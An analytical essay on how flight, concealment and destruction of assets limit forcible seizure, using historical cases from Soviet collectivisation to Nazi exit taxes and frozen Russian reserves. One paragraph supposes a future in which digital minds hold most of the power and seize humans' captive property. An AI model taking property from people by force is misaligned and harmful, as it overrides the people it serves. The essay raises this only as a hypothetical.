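# Asset Flight, Concealment and Destruction as Limits on Forcible Seizure

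## What a seizer gains and what owners can deny

A peasant who learns that the state will take his ox for a collective farm can kill it before the officials arrive, as many Soviet peasants did around 1930. He gets the meat and hide, and the farm is left without an ox to pull its ploughs.

Forcible seizure means taking property by force or the direct threat of it, whether or not a law authorizes it. The seizer can be a state, an occupying army or any other group strong enough to take the property. Force determines who holds the property afterwards, but owners who see a seizure coming can reduce what is left to take by moving, hiding or destroying it.

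Owners can reduce what a seizer gains in three ways. Flight moves an asset, or the claim to it, out of the seizer's reach, as when a merchant ships his silver abroad. Concealment keeps the asset within the seizer's reach but unknown to him, like grain under a barn floor. Destruction means using up, killing, wrecking or disabling an asset so that the seizer gets less from it.

Moving, hiding and destroying an asset may all look like the same loss to the seizer, but they leave the owner in very different positions. A merchant who moves his silver still has it, less the cost of moving it. A family that buries its grain can eat it later, provided nobody finds it and it does not rot. A peasant who slaughters his ox gets only its salvage value, which is what an owner gets by consuming or breaking up an asset, and a few weeks of meat are worth much less than years of ploughing. So an owner will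 normally move or hide what he can, and destroy only what he expects to lose anyway. How readily he destroys it depends a good deal on salvage value. A peasant who expects to lose his ox regardless is better off eating it, even if he has no wish to harm the state. An owner who floods his mine gets nothing back, so he must want the seizer's loss for its own sake, or hope that the prospect of it will keep the seizer away.

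### Mobile wealth as a restraint on rulers

Political writers took an interest in flight and concealment when trade and finance began to produce wealth that rulers found hard to seize. The economist Albert Hirschman traced their argument in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). According to Hirschman, the English theorist James Harrington based his theory of government in the 1650s on landed property alone. When critics objected, Harrington answered with a metaphor from falconry, in which money is the swiftest to fly off while land stays tied to its perch. He took this as a reason to leave money out, since a prince could not rely on such mobile wealth to support an army.

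A century later the French philosopher Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of Laws*, saw the same mobility of wealth as a blessing. Before wealth could escape, he wrote, King John of England imprisoned Jews to obtain their money, and one man had a tooth pulled each day for seven days before he paid ten thousand marks of silver to keep the eighth. Then, on Montesquieu's account, Jewish merchants invented letters of exchange, which let a rich trader hide his wealth and send it anywhere. Commerce became "capable of eluding violence". Princes, he argued, found that great exertions of authority no longer benefited them, and had to govern more prudently than they had intended.

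*Between Usury and the "Spirit of Commerce"* (Trivellato 2016) shows that no person or group invented bills of exchange, which developed in the late Middle Ages as a way of sending funds abroad. The story that Jews invented them is a legend that a Bordeaux lawyer, Estienne Cleirac, was probably the first to print, in 1647. Bills could nonetheless protect wealth from seizure. A merchant could pay in money at one place and have an associate pay it out at another, so no coin travelled for a ruler to intercept. The claim moves, while the metal can stay where it is. A bill is also a small piece of paper that means little to an outsider, which makes the wealth behind it easy to hide.

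The Scottish economist Sir James Steuart argued in *An Inquiry into the Principles of Political Economy* (1767) that industry can survive heavy taxes if they are general, proportional and predictable, but that arbitrary and sudden exactions ruin it and teach people to hoard and hide their wealth. When the statesman's attempts to take private wealth fail, he grows more rapacious and turns to "solid property". Landlords then resent the ruler, who can tax them at will, and envy the moneyed men, who can evade him. Steuart's account is less reassuring than Montesquieu's, because the ability of some owners to escape does not protect the others. It may well make things worse for them, since the ruler still wants revenue and can get it from land.

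In the passage of *The Wealth of Nations* that Hirschman quotes, Adam Smith gives two reasons why the interest on money is harder to tax directly than the rent of land. The first is concealment, because a government can always find out how much land a man has and what it is worth, whereas the size of his stock (roughly, capital) is almost always a secret. Smith adds that a state that tried to overcome this secrecy by inquiring into everyone's private circumstances would cause more vexation than any people could bear. The second reason is flight, because land cannot be removed while stock easily can, which makes its owner "properly a citizen of the world". Smith also points out that capital that leaves takes with it the industry it supported, which dries up the sovereign's other revenue.

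Hirschman treats capital flight as a form of "exit" from a state. Members of an organisation who dislike how it behaves can complain, which he calls "voice", or leave. He is much less optimistic about capital flight than the writers he surveys. In his own time, he argues, capital often fled from governments that meant to tax the excessive privileges of the rich or to share out the gains from growth, and the threat of flight made such reforms costlier or blocked them. The restraint seems to work on good and bad governments alike, since an owner leaves when he expects to lose, whatever the reason. Hirschman adds that capital flight is a weak restraint on the largest and most powerful countries, where owners feel there is nowhere else to go, so even a fully movable asset may have no refuge.

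### Captive and fugitive assets

The economist Mehrdad Vahabi has turned these observations into a theory of the state. In *A positive theory of the predatory state*, Vahabi (2016) sorts assets by how easily a state can take them, which depends on the state's power to grab and its subjects' ability to escape or hide. Economists usually sort goods into public and private ones instead, and ask which a government ought to provide. Captive assets are easy to take because their owners cannot readily move or hide them, while fugitive assets are hard to take because they can escape or be hidden. In Vahabi's theory, how far a state extends depends on the kinds of assets within its reach.

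Oil and other minerals count as captive because Vahabi's distinction depends on whether the asset can get away from the seizer, and an owner cannot take a deposit out of the country. Lawyers use a similar phrase, "fugitive property", in nearly the opposite way. They mean resources without definite boundaries, such as water, wild animals, natural gas and underground crude oil, whose ownership is hard to establish. Oil fits the legal definition because it can seep from under one landowner's field to under a neighbour's.

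A visible asset can still be fugitive. Vahabi gives the example of cocaine, which smugglers hide very successfully. He also acknowledges that technology and institutions affect which assets are movable. A firm can now send its equipment to another country overnight if the government permits it, though physical capital still moves less easily than liquid capital.

Seizers can also make fugitive property captive before they take it. Vahabi's example is the Nazi state's robbery of German Jews. "Aryanization" first converted many kinds of Jewish wealth into bank accounts and investments that the Finance Ministry could assess accurately, and the state then confiscated these assets.

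Vahabi also distinguishes an asset's booty value, which is its worth to whoever takes it by force, from its economic value in a relationship that both sides consent to. The two can differ greatly. He cites Norman Angell, who argued in 1910 that a conqueror could not profit from confiscating the wealth of a modern country, because that wealth rests on credit and contract. Confiscation would undermine both, and the resulting collapse would hurt the conqueror too. A bank may therefore have a high economic value and very little booty value. An oil field's booty value is probably much closer to its economic value, since the oil is worth about as much to one competent operator as to another.

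An asset may be easy to destroy whether it is captive or fugitive. A wheat field before harvest is about as captive as an asset can be, but one person can burn it in an afternoon.

### The net take

Vahabi, in *The Political Economy of Predation*, complains that economists have tended either to count the costs of conflict and neglect the benefits of appropriation, or to model appropriation and leave out the costs. A seizer deciding whether to act needs both on one line. The net take is what he has left after flight, concealment, destruction and the cost of enforcement:

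Net take = V(1 − f)(1 − h)(1 − d) − K

V is the booty value of the property if the seizer gets all of it intact. Owners move a share f out of his reach. Of what remains, they hide a share h that he never finds, then destroy a share d of the rest. K is what he spends on searching, guarding and fighting. The shares multiply because each applies only to what the earlier ones leave, so the formula never counts the same ox as both hidden and slaughtered.

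Seizure is worthwhile only if the net take exceeds R, the amount the seizer could have collected from the owners in taxes, rent or trade by leaving them in place.

Suppose the property is worth 100 to the seizer, enforcement costs 20, and he could get 30 by leaving the owners alone. The owners move some of the property, hide a tenth of the rest, and destroy a quarter of what then remains. The table shows how the 100 is divided if they move 20% of the property and if they move 40%.

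| | f = 0.2 | f = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Moved | 20 | 40 |
| Hidden (h = 0.1) | 8 | 6 |
| Destroyed (d = 0.25) | 18 | 13.5 |
| Taken by the seizer | 54 | 40.5 |
| Cost of enforcement, K | 20 | 20 |
| Net take | 34 | 20.5 |
| Compared with R = 30 | seizure pays | seizure does not pay |

Extra flight cuts what the seizer takes by a quarter, from 54 to 40.5, but it cuts his net take by about 40% because enforcement still costs him 20. With these numbers, seizure beats leaving the owners alone only if he takes more than 50 (K plus R). If the other shares stay as they are, his take falls below 50 once flight passes about 26%, so the owners can make seizure the worse option without denying him most of what they have.

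Flight also improves the owners' position. In the first column, they save 28 of the 100 by moving and hiding it, less the cost of doing so, and have the salvage value of another 18. In the second column, they save 46.

Owners do worse when the asset is fully captive, with f and h both at zero. They would have to destroy more than half of the property to make seizure unprofitable for the same seizer. They would keep the salvage value of what they destroyed, but they would keep the rest only if the seizer foresaw the loss and decided not to attempt the seizure.

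The terms are not fully independent. A seizer can usually find more by searching harder, which lowers h and raises K. This is Smith's point about inquisitions. He can also act without warning, which gives owners less time to move, hide or destroy their assets. The formula is best used to identify which term a piece of historical evidence bears on. It will rarely give a number that is reliable to one decimal place.

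It also leaves out two things that can reverse the answer. First, some seizers want to be rid of the owner more than they want the property. Steuart said that his principles concerned the "cool administration" of government, and left the passions of princes to another branch of politics. Montesquieu's argument has the same limit. As the philosopher Céline Spector explains, it relies on self-interest to regulate the prince because neither reason nor virtue will. A ruler set on breaking a rival can accept a net take of zero, and a rival who burns his own estate helps the ruler break him. Second, K is not always a pure cost. Some people live off the fighting, and its expense will not deter them. Vahabi draws on David Keen's research on civil wars, which describes soldiers and rebels in Sierra Leone who covertly cooperated to exploit diamonds and gained more from waging the war than they would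 have from winning it.

The other omission works in the owners' favour. The formula covers a single seizure, but other owners see it and decide what to invest in next. Arslantaş, Pietri and Vahabi find that confiscation allowed Ottoman sultans to keep taxes low but risked pushing elites out of captive assets and into fugitive ones, which were less productive. The seizer bears this loss later, as lower revenue. In the first column of the table, seizure beats the alternative by only 4, so a future loss worth 5 to the seizer would make it a mistake. A seizer who discounts the future heavily, or does not expect to be around for it, may ignore this loss.

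The same arithmetic applies if the seizer is not human. Digital minds, meaning artificial intelligences or emulations of human brains that run on computers, might one day outnumber biological humans and hold most of the power. Humans would then be the weaker owners, and would own mainly land, energy and matter. If most of that is captive in Vahabi's sense, as his treatment of oil and minerals suggests, flight and concealment would give them little protection, and they would have to rely on destroying what they own or threatening to do so.

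## Estimating how much can be moved out of reach

In the net-take formula, f is the share of the property's value that owners move out of the seizer's reach. To move anything, they need warning, something portable (the asset or a claim to it), and a place beyond the seizer's power where somebody will honour the claim. If any of these is missing, f is zero. For example, a landowner with ten years' notice still cannot move his fields, and a merchant who escapes with his silver needs a port that will let him keep it.

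One way to estimate f is to multiply the value of each kind of asset by the share that owners can move in the time they have, then by the share of that which a foreign refuge is likely to honour, and add up the results. If an owner has three months' warning and his machinery would take a year to dismantle and ship, he can get a quarter of it out. He can send his foreign securities abroad from a local bank in a day, but he sees a one-in-ten chance that the receiving country will freeze them.

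| Asset | Value | Share moved in time | Share honoured abroad | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | 50 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Machinery | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |
| Foreign securities | 30 | 1 | 0.9 | 27 |
| Total | 100 | | | 32 |

Here f is 0.32. If the warning shrinks from three months to a week, f falls only to about 0.27, because the securities can be moved in a day. If the seizer stops the banks from sending securities abroad before the owner acts, f falls to 0.05. Shortening the warning therefore does little to help a seizer take financial wealth unless he can cut it to almost nothing.

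### Warning, and levies on past wealth

The best evidence on how advance warning affects capital flight comes from capital levies, which are one-time taxes on private wealth. States collect them under threat of force and usually leave records of expected and actual revenue. Eichengreen (1989) argued in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* that levies meant to pay off public debt tend to fail in democracies. Property owners' objections delay the levy, which gives them time to send capital abroad. Meanwhile, the emergency that justified the levy recedes. The only successes he found were cases like Japan after the Second World War, where an outside power imposed the levy and suppressed important parts of the democratic process.

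The levies that followed the First World War mostly fit this account. O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, reports substantial capital flight from Germany and Austria, and a Czechoslovak levy of 1920 that raised about half of what the government had expected. Hungary's levy, by contrast, failed because big landowners and small farmers joined forces against it, and the government soon repealed it. Owners who could not move their land abroad could still resist politically.

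O'Donovan objects that Eichengreen took nearly all his evidence from these years. Japan was his only case from after 1945, and several European levies of that period raised much more, with less trouble. The table lists three of them, with yields that O'Donovan takes from a 1959 survey by Robson.

| Levy | Wealth assessed as of | Date of law | Rate | Years to pay | Yield as % of first-year national income |
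|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | June 1945 | August 1945 | 3–20% | 4 | 4.7 |
| Austria | January 1948 | July 1948 | 1.5% a year | 8–22 | 3.4 |
| West Germany | June 1948 | August 1952 | 50% | 30 | 71.4 |

Japan's levy of 1946–47 fell mainly on the richest 2–3% of the population and raised over 10% of national income in the year of collection. West Germany's levy raised much more in total, but slowly. Annual receipts fell from a little over 2.3% of GDP to below 1% by the early 1960s, because the law fixed the debt in money terms while prices and incomes rose. The West German levy is also harder to reconcile with Eichengreen's argument, because a new democracy passed it after years of public negotiation and O'Donovan finds no notable capital flight.

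The date on which wealth is assessed is part of the explanation. Suppose a state announces a 25% levy on wealth, and an owner with 100 can move 40 of it abroad. If the state will assess his wealth next January, he can move the 40 by December, pay 25% of the remaining 60, and save 10 in tax. If the state uses his wealth as of last January, he owes 25 whatever he does now, so moving the 40 only costs him fees, provided the state can still collect.

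In this example the state can collect in full, because the owner has left 60 behind and owes only 25. The same holds whenever the share of his wealth still within reach is at least as large as the rate of the levy. At West Germany's 50%, an owner would have had to get more than half of his wealth out before the state ran short. Outright seizure is a levy of 100%, so the seizer cannot make up for assets that leave by taking more of what stays. Back-dating is therefore of little use to him unless he can get hold of the owner and force him to bring the property back.

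The post-war levies don't show how well back-dating works by itself, because wartime controls on moving money and goods were still in force and the Bretton Woods currency system then added limits on capital movements. O'Donovan counts these limits on flight among the main differences between the two generations of levies. The French levy shows that a government can prevent flight and still raise little. Its rates were low, wholesale prices rose by at least half every year from 1945 to 1948, and taxpayers commonly undervalued what they owned.

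California's proposed billionaire tax, Proposition 40, set its assessment date too late to keep people from leaving first. It would have charged a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. That date was ten months before the vote, but the measure's sponsor, a healthcare workers' union, had filed it in October 2025, so billionaires had more than two months' notice to leave.

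CBS News cites a Stanford University study which found that departing billionaires, including the Google founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had removed about $540 billion from potential taxation. That was 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, so f for this tax was about 0.3 before anyone had voted on it. The study also estimated likely revenue at about $30 billion, compared with the $100 billion supporters promised. A 5% tax on $540 billion would raise only $27 billion, so the known departures explain less than half of the gap. The rest must come from other causes, such as lower valuations or further departures.

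Nobody will find out how much the tax would have collected, because voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count that CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reported. They also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets. Only another ballot measure can undo that ban, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Governor Gavin Newsom had argued that the tax would drive the wealthy out. Brin moved out of the state (exit, in Hirschman's terms) and gave $102 million to a committee that opposed the tax (voice).

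### Property that was already abroad

Property that is already abroad when the seizer arrives can escape seizure even if its owners had no warning. When Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, about a thousand Norwegian merchant ships, roughly four-fifths of the fleet's tonnage, were at sea or in ports that Germany did not control. Many of their owners were in occupied territory, and German-controlled radio ordered the captains to sail to Norwegian, German or neutral ports, but hardly any obeyed. The Norwegian government requisitioned the fleet by decree later that month and ran it from London through a new state company, Nortraship.

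The government also needed foreign courts to accept its title. In *Lorentzen v Lydden* (1942) an English judge gave effect to the Norwegian decree over property in England, partly because the two countries were wartime allies. The f of 0.8 measures only what the seizer failed to get. It makes the outcome look better for the owners than it was, since roughly half of these ships were sunk in the war.

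Like Norway, Kuwait had assets abroad when it was invaded, though these were investments rather than ships. It had invested part of its oil income overseas for decades, and when Iraq invaded in August 1990, those holdings were worth something like $100 billion. The United States and Britain quickly froze them so that nobody acting for Iraq could draw on them, and the United Nations Security Council told member states to protect the assets of Kuwait's legitimate government. The government in exile then used the money to support its citizens and help pay for the war. Iraqi troops captured the oilfields, whose wells they set alight when they retreated, and took the gold and banknotes in the central bank. For the foreign holdings, f was close to 1, but it would have been much lower if the countries where they were held had recognised the occupier.

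### Exit taxes and exchange controls

Jewish emigrants from Nazi Germany had some warning, and many had portable wealth, but the state controlled its transfer abroad. The main tools dated from 1931, before the Nazis took power, when the German government gave the central bank a monopoly on foreign exchange during the banking crisis and introduced a 25% tax on emigrants' wealth. Ritschl (2019), in *Fiscal Destruction*, describes how officials used both against Jews. Hamburg's exchange-control office treated emigrating Jews as suspected capital smugglers, which gave it grounds to take their assets on top of the tax. The Economics Ministry adopted the Hamburg system nationwide in 1936.

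At first the flight tax applied only to fortunes above 200,000 Reichsmarks. The government then cut the threshold to 50,000, so middle-class emigrants had to pay it too. The cut came in May 1934 according to the educational site Lernen aus der Geschichte, though Ritschl dates it to 1933. From 1934 the money emigrants had left after the tax went into a blocked account, and they could convert only part of it into foreign currency.

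That part shrank quickly. Ritschl reports that the conversion office paid out about 80% of the claims on it in 1934 and only 10% in 1938. An emigrant who paid the 25% flight tax and converted the rest at those rates would have got 60% of his wealth out in 1934 and 7.5% in 1938. The payout figures also include service on Germany's foreign debts, so they are a rough guide to what emigrants received. But a report from the period by JTA, a Jewish news agency, also implies heavy losses. It said the state's Gold Discount Bank was buying blocked marks at 6.5% of their value and could resell them in Amsterdam the same day for a little more than 13%. At the bank's buying price, an emigrant who had paid the flight tax kept about 5% of his wealth.

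Statista's *Total value of assets declared by (mostly Jewish) emigrants* puts the wealth declared from 1933 to 1937 at just over 1 billion Reichsmarks. The state took 250 million of this as flight tax and seized or froze another 530 million, leaving a little over a fifth. The totals seem to be reconstructed from the tax receipts, so they omit everyone below the tax threshold and are not much of an independent check.

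Ritschl concludes that these taxes, together with the bureaucratic obstacles, also strongly discouraged emigration and often made it impossible. Families lost most of their property at once if they left, but could still hope to keep some if they stayed. An exit tax can hold owners back only while they expect to lose less by staying, and in November 1938 the regime took away that reason to stay by imposing a levy on the Jews who remained. It charged 20%, later 25%, of the assets it had made Jews declare in April, including any they had since moved or sold. Ritschl believes that the levy contributed to the surge in Jewish flight that followed.

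The treasury received only part of what emigrants lost. Dean writes in *Robbing the Jews* that Nazi leaders tried to secure most of the proceeds for the Reich, but that corruption and private gain were widespread. Ritschl estimates that from 1938 on the state collected perhaps two thirds of registered Jewish wealth, and 70% at most. Owners lived on some of the remainder or gave it to poor relief, and German buyers gained the rest by paying far below market value. Very little of the uncollected third had left the country, so it would be wrong to count it as flight.

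### Sharing account data

Rich democracies now rarely use exchange controls, and their exit taxes usually fall on an emigrant's unrealized gains, taking much less than a quarter of everything he owns. These countries rely more on information. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2014, more than a hundred countries and territories send one another data on the accounts that foreigners hold in their banks. The first exchanges took place in 2017.

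The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that households held offshore financial wealth equal to about a tenth of world GDP in 2022, much as in 2013, but that the untaxed part had fallen by about two-thirds. So owners have largely left their money abroad, but their home governments can now see much more of it. If the owner still lives at home, they can tax the money they can see, so an assessor estimating f for a capital levy should no longer count a declared foreign account as out of reach.

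Data sharing would probably do less for a seizer who wanted the money itself. A foreign bank does not have to hand over the money just because the seizer knows the account exists, and governments that consider a seizure unlawful can stop sending the data. The data are also incomplete, because the original standard leaves out houses and land held directly, and the United States has not joined it. The United States does collect similar data about its own taxpayers under a separate law.

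### What a host country can do

Moving an asset abroad gives the receiving country power over it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about €260 billion in Russian assets, mostly Russian central bank reserves, according to Meduza (2026). Host governments had used the same measure in 1990 to protect Kuwait's investments, but this time they used it against the owner.

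Most of the money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues, costing Euroclear hundreds of millions* (2026) puts Euroclear's share at €204 billion. The European Union had to renew the freeze every six months until December 2025, when it made the freeze indefinite. The EU has not taken the principal, but since July 2024 Euroclear has paid over €8 billion for Ukraine out of its profits from reinvesting the central bank's cash.

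European leaders tried in December 2025 to agree on a plan for using the assets themselves, but failed, mainly because Belgium feared the legal and financial risks. Little had changed by late November 2026. UNN's *24 EU countries supported a new €45 billion loan to Ukraine* (2026) reports broad support for a further loan for 2027, with a decision on how to finance it due in December. The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026) reports that a Euroclear director warned at a hearing on 19 November that alarming the markets could drive investors away and raise the cost of attracting capital to Europe. Hosts therefore have their own reasons for restraint, but in this case they held back only from taking the principal, and Russia still cannot spend the reserves it owns.

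Russia can retaliate against the assets Euroclear holds in Russia. In May 2026 a Moscow court granted in full the Russian central bank's claim against Euroclear, and an appeals court upheld the order in July. Euroclear calls the lawsuit unfounded, but has set aside €162 million this year for claims in Russian courts.

Foreign leasing companies lost control of their aircraft in Russia, even though an airliner can leave a country in a few hours. The lessors demanded the aircraft back, but Russian airlines had possession of them, and in March 2022 the government allowed the airlines to keep them. The Insider, in *Правительство разрешит российским авиакомпаниям еще два года пользоваться иностранными самолетами*, reports 515 foreign-leased aircraft in February 2022. Foreign authorities impounded some, and the airlines returned or bought others, which left 407. At most about a fifth escaped seizure,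 and the true share is lower because the airlines bought some of that fifth. In November 2026 Russia's transport ministry was circulating a draft decree to extend the arrangement from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028.

The lessors' aircraft were at least as mobile as Norway's ships. The outcomes differed because the Norwegian captains refused to serve the seizer, while the Russian airlines that held the aircraft wanted to keep flying them. When someone other than the owner has possession of an asset, f depends mostly on what the holder will do.

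Many lessors have since recovered money. The Russian side has settled claims over 202 of the remaining aircraft, and in June 2025 the High Court in London held war-risk insurers liable for lessors' losses. The Irish Times' *EasyJet sued for $72m by liquidators of Irish arm* (2026) puts the payout due to AerCap, the largest lessor, at more than $1 billion, though Mondaq's *Double Trouble?* notes that an appeal is pending. None of this raises f, because the aircraft are still in Russia, but the settlements make the seizure more expensive. According to Expert's *Минтранс предложил продлить особый режим эксплуатации иностранных самолетов*, Russia spent about 300 billion roubles buying out aircraft, mostly in 2022 and 2023. The airlines need a settlement to fly an aircraft on international routes, and any aircraft without one could still be targeted in a lawsuit.

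### How estimates go wrong

Subtracting what a seizer got from what he expected to find can overstate f, because the shortfall also includes whatever he overestimated. In a column about the same research, Ritschl (2019) notes that Nazi officials believed Germany's Jews, 0.77% of the population, owned up to a fifth of the country's wealth. His own estimates put their share of wealth close to their share of the population. Someone who trusted the officials' figure would have concluded that nearly all of this wealth had escaped, when most of it had never existed. Secret holdings at home can also inflate a shortfall.

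Evidence from taxes may also be misleading about confiscation. Many owners would rather pay 5% than uproot their lives, but would leave if they expected to lose everything. An f estimated from a mild tax is therefore too low for a confiscation that owners can see coming. It is too high if the seizer closes the border first, which someone who plans to take everything has good reason to do. The date also matters, because in the German calculation above the same emigrant gets out 60% of his wealth in 1934 and 7.5% four years later. An average over the whole period would be badly wrong for both years.

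The easiest mistake is probably to count a paper transfer as a real one. Suppose a family owns a mine worth 70 and a foreign bank balance of 30 through a local company, and transfers both to a new company in London. On paper all 100 has left, but a seizer who sends soldiers to the mine still gets 70. Only 30 is out of reach, so f is 0.3. Whether a transfer is real also depends on how the seizer plans to take the property. Brin's departure from California put his fortune beyond a tax based on residence, but it did not move Google's headquarters.

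## Estimating how much can be hidden

In the net-take formula, h is the share of the property still within the seizer's reach that he never finds. An asset is easiest to hide if it is small for its value, needs no upkeep in the open, appears in no record and is known to few people. Gold coins can meet all four conditions, while a cow meets almost none, because it has to graze and the neighbours know who owns it.

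Assets of equal value can differ enormously in size. At the official American price in early 1933, $10,000 bought about 15 kilograms of gold, which takes up less than a litre. The same sum would have bought almost 400 tonnes of wheat at 70 cents a bushel.

| Asset | Small for its value | No upkeep in the open | No record | Few people know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold coins at home | yes | yes | usually | up to the owner |
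| Gold in a bank | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cassava in the ground | no | no | usually | no |
| Undeclared swimming pool | no | no | yes | no |
| Bitcoin | yes | yes | public, but without names | up to the owner |

The more people know about a hidden asset, the less likely it is to stay secret. Suppose each person who knows about a buried chest has a 95% chance of keeping quiet. The chance that all of them do is 77% (0.95^5) for five people and 36% for twenty. If a reward for informers cuts each person's chance to 80%, the five-person figure falls to 33%. These figures assume that each person decides independently. A seizer who arrests one of them and gets the names of the others will have a better chance of finding the chest than these figures suggest.

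### Crops that collectors have to dig up

Grain ripens above ground, and a whole field is ready at about the same time. The farmer has to harvest it quickly and store it for the rest of the year, so a collector who arrives after the harvest finds most of a year's food in one place. The political scientist James C. Scott argued that tubers such as cassava and potatoes are harder to seize, because farmers can leave them in the ground until they need them and a collector has to dig them up himself. Scott called such plants "escape crops", and thought that people in the hills of Southeast Asia grew them partly to stay out of the reach of states. In *Against the Grain* (2017) he added that "History records no cassava states". The newsletter Adjacent Possible quotes his description of grain as "visible, divisible, assessable, storable, transportable".

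*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2022) models and tests this idea. In the model, farmers divide their land between cereals, which a state can tax, and tubers, which it can't. Suppose a field yields 100 units of food under cereals and 80 under tubers. If the state takes 15% of the cereals, the farmer is left with 85 and still grows cereals. If it takes 25%, he is left with 75 and does better with tubers. The state can therefore take at most 20, the amount the farmer would lose by switching to tubers. If tubers yielded only 40, it could take up to 60. The model predicts that states will form where cereals grow much better than tubers, but not on fertile land that suits both equally well.

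The main test uses the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of pre-industrial societies that ranks each one on a five-level scale from no authority above the local community to a large state. A state might have forced its subjects to grow grain, so simply comparing cereal growers with everyone else would be misleading. Mayshar and colleagues instead predicted each society's main crop from climate-based estimates of how many more calories a hectare would yield under cereals than under tubers. They then tested whether the part of crop choice that this calorie advantage explains predicts hierarchy.

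Relying on cereals raised a society by slightly more than one level, roughly the step from a tribe to a small chiefdom. The productivity of the land had no detectable effect once cereals were taken into account. Cereal growers also paid heavier taxes, though that comparison is based on only 56 societies.

Some unmeasured feature of geography could still explain both which crops people grew and where states formed. To address this, Mayshar and colleagues used the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which changed the advantage of cereals over tubers in most countries. They compared the territory of each of 159 modern countries before and after the exchange, using records at fifty-year intervals. Hierarchy increased where the advantage of cereals had increased, but not where land had only become more productive.

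The result from the *Atlas* is less secure than it first looked. Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023), in a replication with the same title, closely reproduced it from the original data and code. But when they capped the most extreme 3% of values for the cereal advantage, the estimated effect of cereals fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. In one version with added climate controls, land productivity predicted hierarchy but cereals did not. They re-examined only this part of the original paper, so the evidence from the exchange of crops is unaffected.

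Newer work also leaves the question open. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) placed 868 cultures on a family tree of languages to infer which traits came first. Grain most likely preceded states, and it predicted later taxation, whereas intensive agriculture was as likely to be a result of state formation as a cause. The method is better at establishing the order of events than their causes, and Opie and Atkinson caution that some samples are small. However, the essay *The Origins of States* reports a paper by David Schönholzer and Pieter François which suggests that crop type did not determine where states arose. In their account, states formed faster in rich environments that people could not easily leave, which makes flight matter more than concealment.

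Even if the cereal result holds, it does not measure h. Tubers are about 70% water, and cassava rots soon after harvest, so a collector who finds and digs up the crop still can't feed a distant army with it. This lowers V and raises K in the formula. The field isn't hidden either, since cassava plants often stand taller than a man. The evidence supports Scott's broad claim that some foods are much harder to take than others, but being out of sight is only part of the reason.

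### The estates of Ottoman officials

Müsadere was the Ottoman sultans' practice of confiscating the estates of officials and others who had grown rich through the state, usually when they died or fell from favour. An official who expects to lose his estate has a reason to own jewels instead of a mill. Arslantaş and colleagues saw this move into fugitive assets as the risk of the practice. In their account, müsadere helped sultans with a dilemma they call a "political Laffer curve", in which too little revenue brings down the state and too much extraction provokes a rebellion. They also show that when their capacity to tax was low, sultans were more inclined to target politically strong elites.

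Arslantaş (2018), in *Drivers and Constraints of State Confiscation of Elite Property*, collected 1,017 confiscation cases from between 1750 and 1839, mostly from the inventories that the sultan's agents drew up when they came to take an estate. More than four-fifths of the targets were officials or provincial elites who collected taxes under contract. Merchants made up less than 5% and artisans less than 1%.

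The sultans mainly targeted fortunes made through the state, and many non-Muslim merchants had bought legal protection from European consulates. These are better explanations than concealment for why merchants kept their wealth.

Full confiscation followed in 59% of the cases. In 21% the state took nothing, and in 20% it accepted a cash payment from the family. The other 41% is not a measure of concealment, because the state sometimes settled for less than it had found. In 1794 an agent valued the estate of Hacı Hasan, a tax contractor from Bursa, at about 723,800 kuruş. Arslantaş (2017), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, reports that his heirs then negotiated a payment of 300,000 in three instalments, which left them almost three-fifths of the estate.

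Bargaining power explains many such outcomes. Arslantaş found that when the sultan sent an agent, belonging to a prominent family made a settlement almost five times as likely relative to full confiscation. In 1786 the grand vizier advised Sultan Abdülhamid I against confiscating the wealth of a major tax contractor in Anatolia, because the contractor's family supplied soldiers for the imperial army and knew the region too well for an appointed official to replace it.

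In the same data, the state was more likely to confiscate estates with a larger share of cash, jewellery, slaves and watches. Arslantaş estimates that an extra ten percentage points of such liquid wealth reduced the chance of no confiscation, relative to full confiscation, by more than a quarter. This seems to contradict the idea of fugitive assets, but jewels are easy to hide and, once an agent has found them, also easy to carry to Istanbul and sell.

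The inventories don't show how much the agents missed. Liquid assets made up 29% of the average estate for which the figure is available, but that counts only what the agents listed. An official who had successfully hidden most of his jewels would be listed as owning few. The stated reasons for sparing an estate are ambiguous too. Of 150 cases with a recorded reason, excessive debt appears in 59 and an insignificant sum in 41. Some of those families were surely poor, but others may have looked poor because they had concealed their wealth before the agents arrived.

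Arslantaş (2026), in *Confiscation as Governance in the Ottoman Empire, 1750-1839*, gives a further reason not to infer h from what the sultans did not take. He interprets müsadere as a selective way of governing, which the state used to discipline its agents and redistribute offices without losing allies it needed. A sultan with that aim might leave a fortune alone even if he knew where it was.

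### Gold the Americans kept

In April 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered people in the United States to hand their gold coin, bullion and gold certificates to the banks by 1 May, in exchange for other money at $20.67 an ounce. Anyone who refused risked a fine of up to $10,000 and ten years in prison. The order exempted rare coins and $100 in gold for each person, but the Treasury withdrew the $100 exemption in December.

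Official figures showed $287 million more gold coin in the country than the authorities could account for by January 1934. The Federal Reserve revised its figures for earlier years to remove the gap, as if the coin had been lost or had left the country long before. Henderson (2010) quotes the footnote in *A Monetary History of the United States* in which Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz reject this revision. Estimated losses, unrecorded exports and coin returned since 1934 added up to less than half of the $287 million. Friedman and Schwartz concluded that people had illegally kept most of it, and put the full amount back into their own figures.

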